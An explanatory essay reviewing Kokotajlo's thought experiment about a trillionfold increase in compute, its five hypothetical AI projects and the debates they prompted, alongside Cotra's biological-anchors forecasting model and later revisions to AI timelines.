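In Kokotajlo's story, a "Compute Fairy" visits Earth in 2016 and makes every computer 10¹² times faster. Memory, bandwidth and everything else that computing needs improve by the same factor. The deep-learning boom of the next five years still happens, but projects like GPT-3 and AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, use 10³⁵ FLOP instead of roughly 10²³. More ordinary projects use 10³² instead of 10²⁰.

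Kokotajlo wanted to know what people could do with the ideas of 2020 and far more compute, so he asked readers to ignore side effects. For example, developers with such fast machines would have no reason to learn how to split training across many chips. But the story doesn't completely separate compute from ideas, because its researchers have five years to experiment on the new machines and would probably discover things that nobody knew in the real 2020. David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, suggested in the comments that the best use of the compute might be to search automatically for better network designs and learning methods, instead of only training bigger versions of existing ones.

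Nobody could do any of this with real machines. One reader assumed a million bit erasures per operation and calculated that, even at the theoretical minimum energy per erasure, 10³⁵ FLOP would take 2.8 times the electricity the world generated in 2022. Kokotajlo didn't need the story to be possible, because he was using it to judge how much compute transformative AI would require with the ideas of 2020.

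He described five projects. He warned that he wasn't an AI scientist and asked readers to imagine the version of each that experts would build:

| Project | What developers would build | How they would use the compute |
|---|---|---|
| OmegaStar | A brain-sized network that plays 30,000 video games | 10³⁰ FLOP per game |
| Amp(GPT-7) | A giant language model, then systems made of many calls to it | 10¹⁷ parameters and 10¹⁷ data points, then 2.5 × 10¹⁷ calls |
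| Crystal Nights | A virtual world in which intelligence evolves | 10³⁵ FLOP, compared with an estimated 10⁴¹ for real evolution |
| Skunkworks | Automated engineering design | A million times more compute per simulation and a million designs |
| Neuromorph | Simulated brains, adjusted until they work | 10¹⁰ brain-years at 10²⁵ FLOP each |

### OmegaStar

AlphaStar has about 10⁸ parameters, which Kokotajlo compared to a tenth of a honeybee's synapses. OmegaStar would have ten million times as many, or about as many as a human brain has synapses. If it practiced StarCraft for as long as AlphaStar did, each step of training would take ten million times more compute:

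10²³ × 10⁷ = 10³⁰ FLOP

Kokotajlo thought this was the most it would need to play as well as AlphaStar, because larger networks seem to need less data to reach a given level. OmegaStar would then spend as long on each of the 30,000 games in Steam, an online store, as AlphaStar had spent on StarCraft. It would keep switching between games so it didn't forget earlier ones. He hoped such a large network would learn skills that work across many games. He put the total at 10³⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the budget, but 30,000 × 10³⁰ is 3 × 10³⁴, nearly a third.

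With the rest of the budget, OmegaStar would learn to predict text, hidden parts of images and the next moments of videos. It would also talk to billions of people through a chatbot and be rewarded for keeping them interested. For text, Kokotajlo relied on Gwern's estimate that a Transformer the size of a brain would match people at predicting words after 10³⁰ FLOP. Gwern had mistaken a loss for a perplexity, and correcting this lowers the figure to about 10²⁸. Kokotajlo also reported, in a footnote, Lukas Finnveden's objection to how Gwern had treated LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a passage. Gwern had assumed that the loss on LAMBADA would fall only as fast as the average loss on text, although it had been falling much faster. Finnveden thought that 10²⁷ FLOP might be enough if the faster progress continued. All these figures are tiny compared with 10³⁵, so the project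 doesn't depend on which is right.

It is harder to say what OmegaStar would be good for. Some people Kokotajlo consulted worried that a network like AlphaStar might get worse at such a size, because the signal that guides training can fade as it passes back through the network. Even if it played every game superbly, one reader, Zach Stein-Perlman, struggled to see how it would automate much of the economy or speed up AI research. Kokotajlo suggested four questions to ask about any such system:

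- What skills would it need?
- Does its training reward those skills?
- Is the network big enough to develop them?
- Does training last long enough?

OmegaStar's size and budget make the last two questions easy to answer. The second question is harder. Games reward planning and quick adaptation, but they usually provide clear goals and fast feedback, which someone negotiating a contract or running a laboratory may not get. Cotra's long-horizon estimates allow for this. Kokotajlo later wrote that one way his hypothetical could fail was if 10³⁵ FLOP produced impressive chatbots but nothing that could handle long projects. He thought this unlikely, since the same limit would have to apply to every method of learning, including simulated evolution.

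### Amp(GPT-7)

GPT-7 is Kokotajlo's name for a hypothetical Transformer with 10¹⁷ parameters, trained on 10¹⁷ pieces of text, audio and video. It would have nearly 600,000 times GPT-3's parameters and more than 300,000 times its training data. He expected its loss to be about a quarter of GPT-3's. He estimated that GPT-3's loss was half of GPT-1's, so he asked readers to imagine an improvement twice as big as the one from GPT-1 to GPT-3.

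The 2020 compute formulas give a similar result, a loss 27–29% of GPT-3's, but they include no term for irreducible loss. By the refitted Chinchilla formula, the loss on text would fall only 9%, from 2.01 nats to 1.82, although the part above the irreducible loss would shrink about a hundredfold. Both calculations extrapolate far beyond the data used to fit the formulas. If the Chinchilla estimate is roughly right, GPT-7 would predict text about as well as anything could. Gwern and nostalgebraist disagreed about whether it would also be far more intelligent than GPT-3.

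The training data might not exist either. GPT-7 would need almost 7,000 times as many data points as Meta used for Llama 3, so most would have to come from audio and video. Kokotajlo acknowledged that data might run short, but he expected a shortage to delay transformative AI by a couple of years rather than prevent it.

After training GPT-7, developers would let the public write prompts that turn it into a library of functions. One function might split a vague question into precise ones, another might write a plan, and a third might score a text for accuracy. Others would search the web, click on links or train a new copy of the model. People could then combine these functions. To check an article, for example, one function would divide it into paragraphs, another would extract the factual claims, a third would write search queries, and a fourth would compare the claims with the search results.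 A function that writes articles could call this process as one step.

Kokotajlo called a large combination of this kind a bureaucracy. The most ambitious one would run continuously, reading new information, leaving notes for itself, and making and carrying out plans, with its goals written in a text file. Developers would generate 50,000 different versions and let each make 100 million calls to GPT-7, which is about three years at one call a second. They would then keep the best, vary them, and repeat for 50,000 generations.

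Developers have since built much smaller systems in which language models use tools, keep notes and pass work to other copies. GPT-6 Astra has two scores on ARC-AGI-3, from tests that differed only in the software around the model. The scores support Kokotajlo's idea that a good arrangement of calls to a model can achieve more than the model alone, but they don't show what artificial evolution would add.

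### Where the Amp budget falls short

Kokotajlo calculated the compute for the evolutionary stage in a footnote:

50,000 × 50,000 × 10⁸ × 10¹⁷ × 6 = 1.5 × 10³⁵ FLOP

The factors are the number of versions, the number of generations, the calls each version makes, GPT-7's parameters, and 6 FLOP per parameter. Their product is already over the budget. Training GPT-7 would take another 6 × 10³⁴ FLOP by the usual rule, which Kokotajlo rounded down to 10³⁴.

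A reader pointed out two mistakes. The first made the project look too expensive. Running a trained model takes only 2 FLOP per parameter, and Kokotajlo thanked the reader for this correction. The second made it look much too cheap, because the calculation treats every call as a single token. A call that reads a question and writes a useful answer takes hundreds or thousands of tokens, and a function that calls other functions takes more. The table shows the effect of each correction, assuming 1,000 tokens per call in the last row:

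| Assumptions | Evolutionary stage (FLOP) | Total with training (FLOP) | Compared with the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 FLOP per parameter, 1 token per call | 1.5 × 10³⁵ | 2.1 × 10³⁵ | 2.1 times |
| 2 FLOP per parameter, 1 token per call | 5 × 10³⁴ | 1.1 × 10³⁵ | 1.1 times |
| 2 FLOP per parameter, 1,000 tokens per call | 5 × 10³⁷ | 5 × 10³⁷ | 500 times |

After training GPT-7, developers would have 4 × 10³⁴ FLOP left. At 1,000 tokens per call, that is enough for 2 × 10¹⁴ calls, or about 1,400 versions over 1,400 generations. Alternatively, they could make the original number of calls with a smaller model, such as one with 10¹⁴ parameters, which would still be more than 500 times larger than GPT-3.

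The mistake is therefore less damaging than a factor of 500 suggests, but it raises the question of what 50,000 generations would achieve that 1,400 wouldn't. The reviewer who had praised Kokotajlo's change of question made a similar criticism. By Kokotajlo's original way of counting, the compute used to train GPT-3 would be enough to run a small version of the same experiment, with about 1,600 versions over 1,600 generations, each making a day's worth of calls. Nobody had tried this, and the reviewer asked what 1,600 generations would be too few to achieve.

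### Crystal Nights

Some people think that intelligence depends on an ingredient that current neural networks lack. Kokotajlo proposed searching for it by repeating evolution in a simulation. Developers would build a virtual planet and fill it with simple creatures whose virtual genes describe their bodies and minds. They could run the simulation for a billion years of game time if necessary.

Kokotajlo took his estimate of the computation done by real evolution from Cotra. She assumed that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any time and that the average one had a nervous system like a tiny worm's, which performs about 10⁴ FLOP per second. Together they would perform 10²⁵ FLOP per second. Over a billion years, or about 3 × 10¹⁶ seconds, that comes to 3 × 10⁴¹ FLOP, or roughly 10⁴¹. Crystal Nights would therefore have to be about a million times more efficient than evolution. Kokotajlo also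 cited an earlier estimate of 10³⁸ to 10⁵¹ FLOP by Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, who study long-term risks from technology. By that estimate, Crystal Nights would have to be between a thousand and 10¹⁶ times more efficient.

Kokotajlo thought a millionfold saving was plausible because evolution is so wasteful. Developers could start with large-brained land animals, which he guessed might save a factor of ten or a hundred. They could reduce the energy that big brains need, let parents pass on part of what they had learned, and prevent contests that help no species, such as growing ever larger antlers. They could also scatter the landscape with puzzles that dispense food when a creature solves them. He compared this to dog breeding, which changes animals much faster than natural selection does. But he gave a number only for the first shortcut, so the others would have to save a further factor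 of 10,000 or more.

A reader who worked in aerospace questioned whether anyone could yet build a virtual world good enough to produce transformative AI. Kokotajlo replied that the world needn't be accurate, only complex in the right ways, and that its designers could choose physical laws that were easy to compute and favorable to intelligence. The designers would still have to know which kinds of complexity produce intelligence. If they had to find out by trial and error, each failed world would use up some of the available compute.

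Kokotajlo later made another argument to Joseph Carlsmith, who had estimated the brain's computing power. Kokotajlo asked how many chimpanzees a breeding program would need to produce a species as intelligent as humans. If the answer was less than a trillion, Crystal Nights should work, provided it began with something as smart as a chimp. A budget of 10³⁵ FLOP is about the right size for this. At Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a human brain, it would run brains for a total of about 3 trillion years, or three years for each of a trillion animals, not counting the compute needed to simulate their environment.

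Carlsmith answered that starting with something as smart as a chimp assumes much of the work is already done. Kokotajlo had suggested that OmegaStar might provide the starting point, since people talking with it would probably think it was smarter than a chimp. Carlsmith thought GPT-3 might well seem smarter than a chimp too, because chimps can't talk. Kokotajlo accepted that an easy path from chimps to AGI wouldn't imply an easy path from GPT-3.

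### Skunkworks

Skunkworks has the best real precedent. NASA's ST5 spacecraft carried antennas designed by a computer program that generated shapes, simulated their performance, changed them slightly and repeated the process. In tests on a model of the spacecraft, two conventional antennas designed by a contractor were 38% efficient, while two of the program's antennas were 93% efficient. The program's antenna also took about three person-months to design and build, compared with five for the conventional one.

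With a trillion times more compute, engineers could use a million times more on each simulation and run a million simulations, testing 1,000 variations of a design in each of 1,000 generations. The changes could be random, or a copy of OmegaStar might choose them more intelligently. Kokotajlo wasn't sure this would be transformative. He mentioned molecular machines as one possibility, and feared that small states and other groups might find it easier to build weapons of mass destruction.

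The aerospace reader objected that computation often isn't what holds engineers back. For example, predicting how propellant sloshes around a tank in zero gravity requires good experimental data, which a faster computer can't supply. Kokotajlo largely agreed, and said that even all 10³⁵ FLOP wouldn't make a simulation perfectly accurate. He argued that simulations were already accurate enough to be useful, so better ones should be more useful, but he didn't know whether that would be enough to change the world. The objection applies to any project that has to learn about the physical world, but it is weakest for problems like antenna design, where engineers already know the relevant physics well.

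### Neuromorph and the worm

For Neuromorph, developers would scan a human brain and build a simulation that matched the scan as closely as possible. They would fill in missing details randomly but in a biologically plausible way. The simulation wouldn't have the scanned person's memories or personality. It would probably produce gibberish at first, so developers would run it for a simulated year to see whether it learned anything.

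Kokotajlo used the Hodgkin–Huxley model, which describes the electrical behavior of a neuron in detail and takes 1.2 million FLOP per second for each one. With roughly 10¹¹ neurons, a brain takes about 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, and a year of activity takes 3 × 10²⁴, which he rounded up to 10²⁵. Developers could then adjust the simulation over 100,000 generations of 100,000 brains:

10⁵ × 10⁵ × 10²⁵ = 10³⁵ FLOP

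Rohin Shah applied the same method to *C. elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons. Simulating 100 generations of 100 worms for a day each would take:

302 × 86,400 × 1.2 million × 10,000 ≈ 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

He estimated the cost at about $3. He asked why nobody had convincingly simulated the worm if Neuromorph had a good chance of producing human-level intelligence.

Kokotajlo replied that Neuromorph was the project he thought least likely to succeed, though he still gave it more than an even chance. He added that it aimed only for a working brain, whereas researchers who simulate worms usually want to reproduce a real animal. He also said a worm might be harder to simulate per neuron. Every worm has the same 302 neurons with the same connections, so its genes could give each neuron its own instructions, while the human genome is far too small to do this for a whole brain.

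Shah answered that even if worms were a hundred times harder, the experiment would cost only $300. Suzuki and colleagues had already tried this kind of search in 2005, using an evolutionary algorithm to set the values in a worm simulation, and the simulation showed some wormlike behavior. Kokotajlo thought this might count as a success, depending on how wormlike the behavior was, but neither he nor Shah had studied the research closely.

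Their deeper disagreement was about missing details. Shah expected developers to discover that they didn't know how to connect the neurons or feed signals into the brain, and to run into many other problems that nobody could foresee without trying it. He thought that if they guessed, the brain would produce gibberish forever, and if they tried every combination, they would run out of compute. Kokotajlo had heard that neural networks "want to work", meaning that they often learn something even when parts of the design are wrong, so he expected the brain to perform at least as well as an ordinary network of the same size. A former neuroscientist in the discussion was more optimistic than either of them. He or she thought that simpler simulations, which copy what groups of neurons do without modeling every electrical detail, would need much less than a trillionfold increase in compute.

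Shah's objection is strong because the worm experiment can be run on a real computer. If the $3 experiment failed, that would show that compute wasn't the obstacle, though it wouldn't rule out the other projects, which don't copy a nervous system.

### From large numbers to abilities

The reviewer's main criticism of all five projects was that Kokotajlo described what developers would put in and left readers to assume that something marvelous would come out. The reviewer wrote that one could replace the whole account of Skunkworks with the remark that a trillion times more compute would presumably be useful for engineering simulations.

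Kokotajlo agreed that he could have argued much more for the results. He hadn't because the post was already long and he had hoped that readers would object to particular designs, so that he could answer them. He was also uneasy about publishing plans for AGI, and chose a trillionfold increase partly to keep them safely beyond what developers could really build. He would have argued that AlphaStar was superhuman at StarCraft, so OmegaStar should be superhuman at every game, and that Amp would combine the strengths of language models with those of ordinary software. The claim about AlphaStar is too strong, since it ranked above 99.8% of rated players but didn't surpass the very best.

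Kokotajlo gave a fuller answer to Carlsmith, who said the post seemed to rely on how enormous a trillion sounds. He wrote that a trillion didn't feel like anything to him, and that he had described the projects to make the number concrete. He called them an intuition pump, a story meant to prompt a judgment rather than prove a conclusion. His underlying argument was that extending scaling trends to systems as large as OmegaStar and Amp already predicted impressive results, and that larger models had also begun to show few-shot learning and transfer between tasks. He expected these abilities to grow and new ones to appear. He admitted that he had never written out this argument to his satisfaction and might be overrating it.

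They also discussed whether the same exercise would have misled people in the past. Kokotajlo thought it wouldn't have, because nobody had scaling trends to extend. He thought leading AI researchers in 2010 would have doubted that Amp could even write grammatical English. He conceded that people could have made similar claims for Neuromorph and Skunkworks in earlier eras, and said that these two contributed only a little to his confidence.

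His case therefore depends mostly on the other three projects. Two of them, OmegaStar and Amp, work only if scaling keeps producing broader abilities. Someone who doubts that it will, as nostalgebraist did, has little reason to be persuaded by a description of a larger model. The thought experiment is more useful for showing that person which assumption they reject.

Carlsmith and Kokotajlo both expected the GPT trends to continue for at least a few more orders of magnitude, but they disagreed about what this would produce. Carlsmith cited DeepMind's finding that scale had helped its Gopher model less with mathematics, logical reasoning and common sense than with other subjects. On some tests, including high-school mathematics, Gopher did worse than smaller models. DeepMind's researchers concluded that scale alone was unlikely to bring breakthroughs on some kinds of reasoning.

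Later gains in mathematics came largely from reinforcement learning. This fits DeepMind's warning about scale alone, but it doesn't count against Kokotajlo's hypothetical, which allowed developers to use any method known in 2020. AlphaStar had already used reinforcement learning, and OmegaStar would have combined it with text prediction.

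## From a trillionfold increase to a date

Kokotajlo described his five projects to get readers to estimate the probability that 10³⁵ FLOP or less would be enough to train transformative AI (TAI) with the ideas of 2020. He thought almost everyone would agree that *some* amount of compute would be enough, so he asked about a large but limited amount.

His own answer was 90%. He couldn't think of a plausible way for all five projects to fail, so on his own reasoning alone he would have said 99%, but he lowered it to allow for mistakes and for other people's judgment. As far as he could tell, Cotra's distribution had its median near 10³⁵ FLOP, which amounts to an answer of 50%. He had spent months trying different settings in her spreadsheet, and this input accounted for more of the difference between their timelines than any other.

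Kokotajlo calculated that someone who answered 80% and otherwise agreed with Cotra should expect TAI around 2040 instead of 2050. Published results from Cotra's model allow a rough check. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports that the model gives a probability of about 8% that developers can afford the necessary compute by 2030, and 46% by 2050. Raising 50% to 80% multiplies these probabilities by 1.6 if they rise in proportion. The new median is then the year when the old probability was 31%, or about 2042 on a straight line between the two published figures. Kokotajlo's own answer of 90% gives about 2040.

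After publishing the post, Kokotajlo talked to a few people whose answers were below 80%, and added some ways the projects could fail. One was that the scaling laws might break. He thought there was about a 20% chance that they would break within the next six orders of magnitude (OOMs) of compute, and that the giant language model probably wouldn't work if they did. He was less concerned about a break between six and twelve OOMs, since nobody would be using that much compute soon.

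### How Cotra turned compute into years

In AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), a podcast interview, Cotra defined TAI as software that makes the economy grow ten times faster, so that it doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25. Her model estimates when somebody could afford to train such software. As *Transformative AI and Compute* explains, it multiplies three quantities:

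effective compute = FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on the largest training run × gain from better algorithms

Effective compute treats a better algorithm as if it were extra hardware. If researchers find a way to get the same result with half the operations, each operation counts twice. Cotra made these assumptions in 2020:

- A dollar buys 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020. The price of compute then halves about every two and a half years and levels off after a millionfold improvement by 2100.
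- The largest training run costs $1 billion in 2025. Spending doubles every two years until 2040, then grows more slowly until it reaches 1% of the output of the largest national economy.
- The compute needed for a given result halves every 2 to 3.5 years, up to a limit that depends on the anchor.

She regarded the price forecast as her least reliable, especially after 2040. To show that the forecast was possible, she described how compute could become 144 times cheaper in about 20 years. Better transistors would make it 3 times cheaper, and chips designed for deep learning would make it another 6 times cheaper. Chipmakers could halve the cost of compute three more times by spreading their research costs over more years, accepting lower prices and producing in greater volume.

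The following table is a simplified version of her calculation. It assumes that algorithms become twice as efficient every two and a half years and that the American economy grows 3% a year from $21 trillion in 2020, and it leaves out the gradual leveling off:

| Year | FLOP per dollar | Largest training run | Gain from algorithms | Effective compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4 × 10¹⁷ | $1 billion | 4 times | 1.6 × 10²⁷ |
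| 2030 | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ | $5.7 billion | 16 times | 1.4 × 10²⁹ |
| 2040 | 2.6 × 10¹⁹ | $180 billion | 256 times | 1.2 × 10³³ |
| 2050 | 4.1 × 10²⁰ | $510 billion | 4,100 times | 8.6 × 10³⁵ |

Effective compute passes 10³⁵ FLOP in the late 2040s, close to Cotra's median date. At these rates, lowering the estimate of the compute TAI requires by one order of magnitude makes its expected date about three years earlier.

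The date also depends heavily on the conversion from compute to years, as a forecasting tournament in 2022 showed. Among the participants were superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records. Hadshar, working with the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, put their median forecasts into Cotra's model and left her estimates of the compute TAI requires unchanged:

| | Cotra | Superforecasters |
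|---|---|---|
| Price of compute halves every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Spending on it doubles every | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Compute needed for a given result halves every | 2–3.5 years | 1.6 years |
| Chance of affordable TAI compute by 2050 | 46% | about 20% |
| Median date for TAI | 2050 | about 2090 |

The superforecasters' inputs push the model's forecast for TAI back by 40 years, four times the shift Kokotajlo proposed, even with the same estimate of how much compute TAI needs. Spending growth accounts for more of this delay than any other input. The comparison is imperfect because the tournament asked about the retail price of chips and efficiency in image recognition, which aren't quite what Cotra was forecasting. The superforecasters probably wouldn't have accepted her model, because they put the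 chance of TAI by 2070 at 3.75%, while the model gave about 35% with their inputs.

Cotra was much closer on spending. Hadshar reported that by 2023 the superforecasters' figure for the largest training run in 2024 was already wrong. Training Grok 4 in 2025 would have cost about $0.3–1.2 billion if GPT-3 cost $1.3–4.6 million to train and compute then became six times cheaper.

### Whether 12 orders of magnitude say anything about 6

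In *Review of Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, Shimi, Collman and Perret found Kokotajlo's projects worrying and agreed that they made it more likely that 10³⁵ FLOP or less would be enough for TAI. But they didn't see why this meant TAI would come sooner, because nobody would have that much compute in the near future. Kokotajlo replied that he didn't expect anyone to, but that if 12 OOMs would very likely be enough, then 6 was more likely to be enough than he would otherwise have thought.

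Shimi objected to that inference. He argued that if someone shows how to make a product for a trillion dollars, that is no reason to think anyone could make it for a million. If the cheaper method worked, the person could have described it instead.

An invented example shows what is at stake. Suppose a forecaster begins by spreading the probability evenly over 0 to 24 OOMs more compute than GPT-3, and the thought experiment then persuades them that 12 or fewer will be enough with 80% probability instead of 50%. They might increase all the probabilities below 12 in proportion, or they might decide that the projects say nothing about amounts below 6:

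| Additional compute needed for TAI | Before | Increase in proportion | Increase only from 6 to 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 OOMs | 12.5% | 20% | 12.5% |
| 3–6 OOMs | 12.5% | 20% | 12.5% |
| 6–12 OOMs | 25% | 40% | 55% |
| 12–24 OOMs | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| Median | 12 OOMs | 7.5 OOMs | 8.7 OOMs |

The chance that 6 OOMs are enough rises from 25% to 40% in one case and doesn't change in the other. The median falls considerably in both, so someone could accept Shimi's objection and still move their median date many years earlier. To leave the median almost unchanged, they would have to take the objection much further, for example by putting all the extra probability between 11 and 12 OOMs, which would lower the median only to 11.1.

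Kokotajlo defended the proportional increase by comparing TAI to a bridge. Suppose you know little about construction and think a bridge near your town might need anywhere from 100 to a billion tons of steel. You then learn that the world's longest bridge needed 450,000 tons. You would rule out the largest amounts and become more confident in all the smaller ones, including 100 and 1,000 tons, rather than moving all the probability to 100,000 tons.

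Another participant answered that this works only for someone who knows nothing about how the possibilities are related, and gave the example of a game with two fair coins. You score 1 if the first coin lands heads. If it lands tails, you score 2 when the second coin is heads and 3 when it is tails. The chances of the three scores are 50%, 25% and 25%. If you see that the second coin is heads, a score of 3 is impossible, and increasing the other two chances proportionally would make a score of 1 twice as likely as a score of 2. But the coins are independent, so both scores have a 50% chance.

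TAI could work the same way. Someone might think that a few methods would have to combine unexpectedly well for TAI to need less than 4 OOMs. Learning that a brain-sized network would succeed with 12 OOMs wouldn't make that combination more likely. Kokotajlo pointed out that the coin example still obeys the usual rule, because seeing heads also rules out half of the ways to score 1. He accepted that evidence could affect the possibilities unequally, and that his choice to write about 12 OOMs instead of 6 was some evidence that 6 wouldn't be enough.

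Kokotajlo had another argument that didn't depend on proportional increases. A forecaster who gives 80% to 12 OOMs or fewer but only 20% to 6 or fewer must put 60% on the range in between. Kokotajlo drew the least extreme distribution he could that fit. It gave 1% to needing one more OOM, 2% to two, 3% to three and so on, then fell steeply after 12. He thought nobody knew enough about AI to be so much more confident in 11 than in 13, and that someone who gives 80% to 12 or fewer should give at least 50% to 9 or fewer and perhaps 25% to 6 or fewer. Shimi found the steep drop reasonable, because if developers had all that compute and still failed, another factor of ten probably wouldn't fix the problem.

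The participant with the coins concluded that the right increase for small amounts was somewhere between none and the full proportion, and the argument probably can't establish more than that. If scaling keeps working, Kokotajlo's projects give a good reason to doubt that TAI needs more than 10³⁵ FLOP. But evidence about 10²⁶ or 10²⁹ FLOP has to come from systems that people can build, and GPT-3 was more relevant to those amounts than any of his five projects.

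### How much effective compute grew

Developers have since achieved part of the trillionfold increase. Grok 4, released five years after GPT-3, used about 1,600 times as much training compute, or 3.2 orders of magnitude more. The contribution of algorithms is harder to estimate because researchers have to work out how much compute an older method would have needed to produce the same result.

Cotra warned in 2020 that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of her model. Her main evidence was a study of image recognition by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI. They found that training a network to match AlexNet, a model from 2012, took 44 times less compute by 2019, so the requirement had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for TAI because researchers couldn't measure their progress towards it directly and might have to solve several separate problems.

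Progress on language models was much faster. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander uses Epoch AI figures showing a 3.0-fold yearly gain from algorithms, compared with about 1.3-fold in Cotra's model. He explains that matching AlexNet was an easy task and researchers had already found the simplest ways to improve at it, while the most advanced systems still had much more room for simple improvements. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) reaches a similar figure, about 3.5-fold, by relating training compute to the length of the tasks that models can complete.

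*Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* gives a far higher figure. It estimates how quickly the compute needed to match an earlier leading model's abilities falls. A reader objected that the result depended mainly on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could easily match them with much less. The reader expected the estimate to drop close to the others without these two models.

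Here are the gains each rate would produce over five years:

| Estimate | Yearly gain | Gain over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's assumption in 2020 | 1.2–1.4 times | 0.4–0.8 OOMs |
| Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7 times | 1.1 OOMs |
| Epoch AI's figure, used by Alexander | 3.0 times | 2.4 OOMs |
| Estimate from task length | 3.5 times | 2.7 OOMs |
| Catching up with earlier leading models | 60 times | 8.9 OOMs |

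The last row mainly shows how much depends on the definition, since nobody has shown that such a rate lasted five years. Under the two estimates above it, algorithms and hardware together supplied 5.6 to 5.9 OOMs between GPT-3 and Grok 4. In a footnote, Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* puts the growth of effective compute at about 15 times, or 1.2 OOMs, a year. If growth has continued at roughly that rate, developers passed 6 OOMs in late 2025.

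They did so without producing TAI by Cotra's definition, since the world economy isn't growing ten times faster. This counts against anyone who was confident that 6 OOMs would be enough. It also makes the dispute with Shimi less important for current forecasts. Once the two forecasters in the invented example rule out everything below 6 OOMs, they give the range from 6 to 12 probabilities of 67% and 73%.

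Forecasts could still become shorter, because effective compute grew much faster than Cotra had expected. Alexander reports that it grew about 3.6-fold a year in Cotra's model and in a later version by Tom Davidson, whereas Epoch's figures imply 10.7-fold growth. Six orders of magnitude take almost eleven years at the slower rate and a little under six at the faster one. Davidson's version also allowed for AI speeding up AI research, and gave a median of 2043. When John Crox put Epoch's figures into it, the median moved to 2030.

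This calculation assumes that efficiency gains on current tasks reduce the compute needed for TAI by the same factor, which Cotra doubted. It also depends on a growth rate that will be hard to maintain if spending and chip production reach their limits around 2030. Experience with her model still shows that a forecaster could agree with her about the brain and about 10³⁵ FLOP, yet be wrong by decades by getting one growth rate wrong.

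### Cotra's revision in 2022

Cotra shortened her forecast two years after the report. Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, gave these approximate figures:

| | 2020 | August 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of TAI by | 2032 | 2026 |
| Chance by 2036 | 15% | 35% |
| 50% chance by | 2050 | 2040 |
| 60% chance by | 2064 | 2050 |

Her new median matches the one Kokotajlo had calculated for someone who answered 80%, but she reached it mostly for other reasons. The most important was that she thought she had set the standard for TAI too high. She had imagined a system that could do almost everything a remote worker can, especially in science. She now thought that automating most of the work in AI research would be enough, because the resulting systems could help develop ones that automate the rest. For example, if researchers needed ten more years to build an AI scientist,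 AI that made them ten times faster would reduce that to one year.

This also reduced how much training she thought was necessary. She had expected a transformative model to need practice at mastering unfamiliar skills, with each attempt taking perhaps hours or longer. An AI that writes code for machine-learning experiments could manage without this ability, because it would have a huge amount of existing code to learn from and could test many small changes quickly. She therefore thought it more likely that a language model about as large as a brain would be enough, with much less training of other kinds.

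Other changes came from correcting her inputs. She had based the price of compute on an older chip, on rental prices that big companies didn't have to pay, and on the assumption that developers used only a third of a chip's capacity. Correcting all three cut her estimate of the price of compute in 2020 by nearly a factor of ten. She also expected profits from AI to attract more money for research, which would make hardware and algorithms improve faster than she had previously assumed. Several benchmark results had also surprised forecasters, but the continued success of scaling changed her forecast only modestly, because her model already included an 80% chance that scaling the methods of 2020 would eventually work.

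Some evidence pointed to a later date. Her model started from a network of fixed size, so the Chinchilla result meant training it would take more data than she had assumed. Writing about four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, she was also surprised that companies hadn't found more profitable uses for language models, which suggested that the models might be less impressive than they seemed.

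One reader doubted that automating researchers would speed up progress so much, because the best results on two of the benchmarks that had surprised forecasters came from fairly simple methods and enormous amounts of compute. A laboratory of tireless AI researchers would still have to wait for its experiments to run. This is a strong objection to a tenfold speedup, though not to some smaller one.

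Others noticed that her probability of TAI rose by 3.75 percentage points a year from 2036 to 2040, but by only 1 point a year over the next decade. Cotra defended this kind of slowdown in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*. She argued that spending was growing quickly because it had started so low, and that developers would find it hard to keep increasing it if tens of billions of dollars per model hadn't produced TAI by the 2040s. One reader who had raised the point agreed that growth would slow eventually, but thought nobody could be sure it would happen around 2040.

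Cotra described the numbers as volatile. She worried that concern for her reputation might be making her change her mind too slowly, but also that most of her friends expected TAI soon and that she rarely imagined slow progress in detail.

### Kokotajlo's later forecasts

Kokotajlo later helped write *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions*, Lifland, who also worked on the scenario, found that progress in 2025 had been somewhat slower than it predicted. At that pace, the scenario's rapid advance to superintelligence would run from mid-2028 to mid-2030. At the time, Kokotajlo's median estimate for the full automation of coding was 2029, and he expected superintelligence about a year later. Lifland expected coding to be automated in the early 2030s and superintelligence to follow about two years after that.

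In early 2026, Kokotajlo and his colleagues estimated that the length of the software tasks AI systems could complete was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months. The same update moved his median forecast for an automated coder to mid-2028. His later forecasts could start from the measured performance of real systems, whereas in 2021 he had to imagine a trillionfold increase in compute to argue about what larger systems might do.

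His group's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) lists Cotra's report among earlier forecasting methods. It notes that Davidson's model and Epoch's GATE kept her way of estimating the compute AGI requires but added the effect of automating AI research. Cotra had given that effect as her main reason for expecting TAI sooner.
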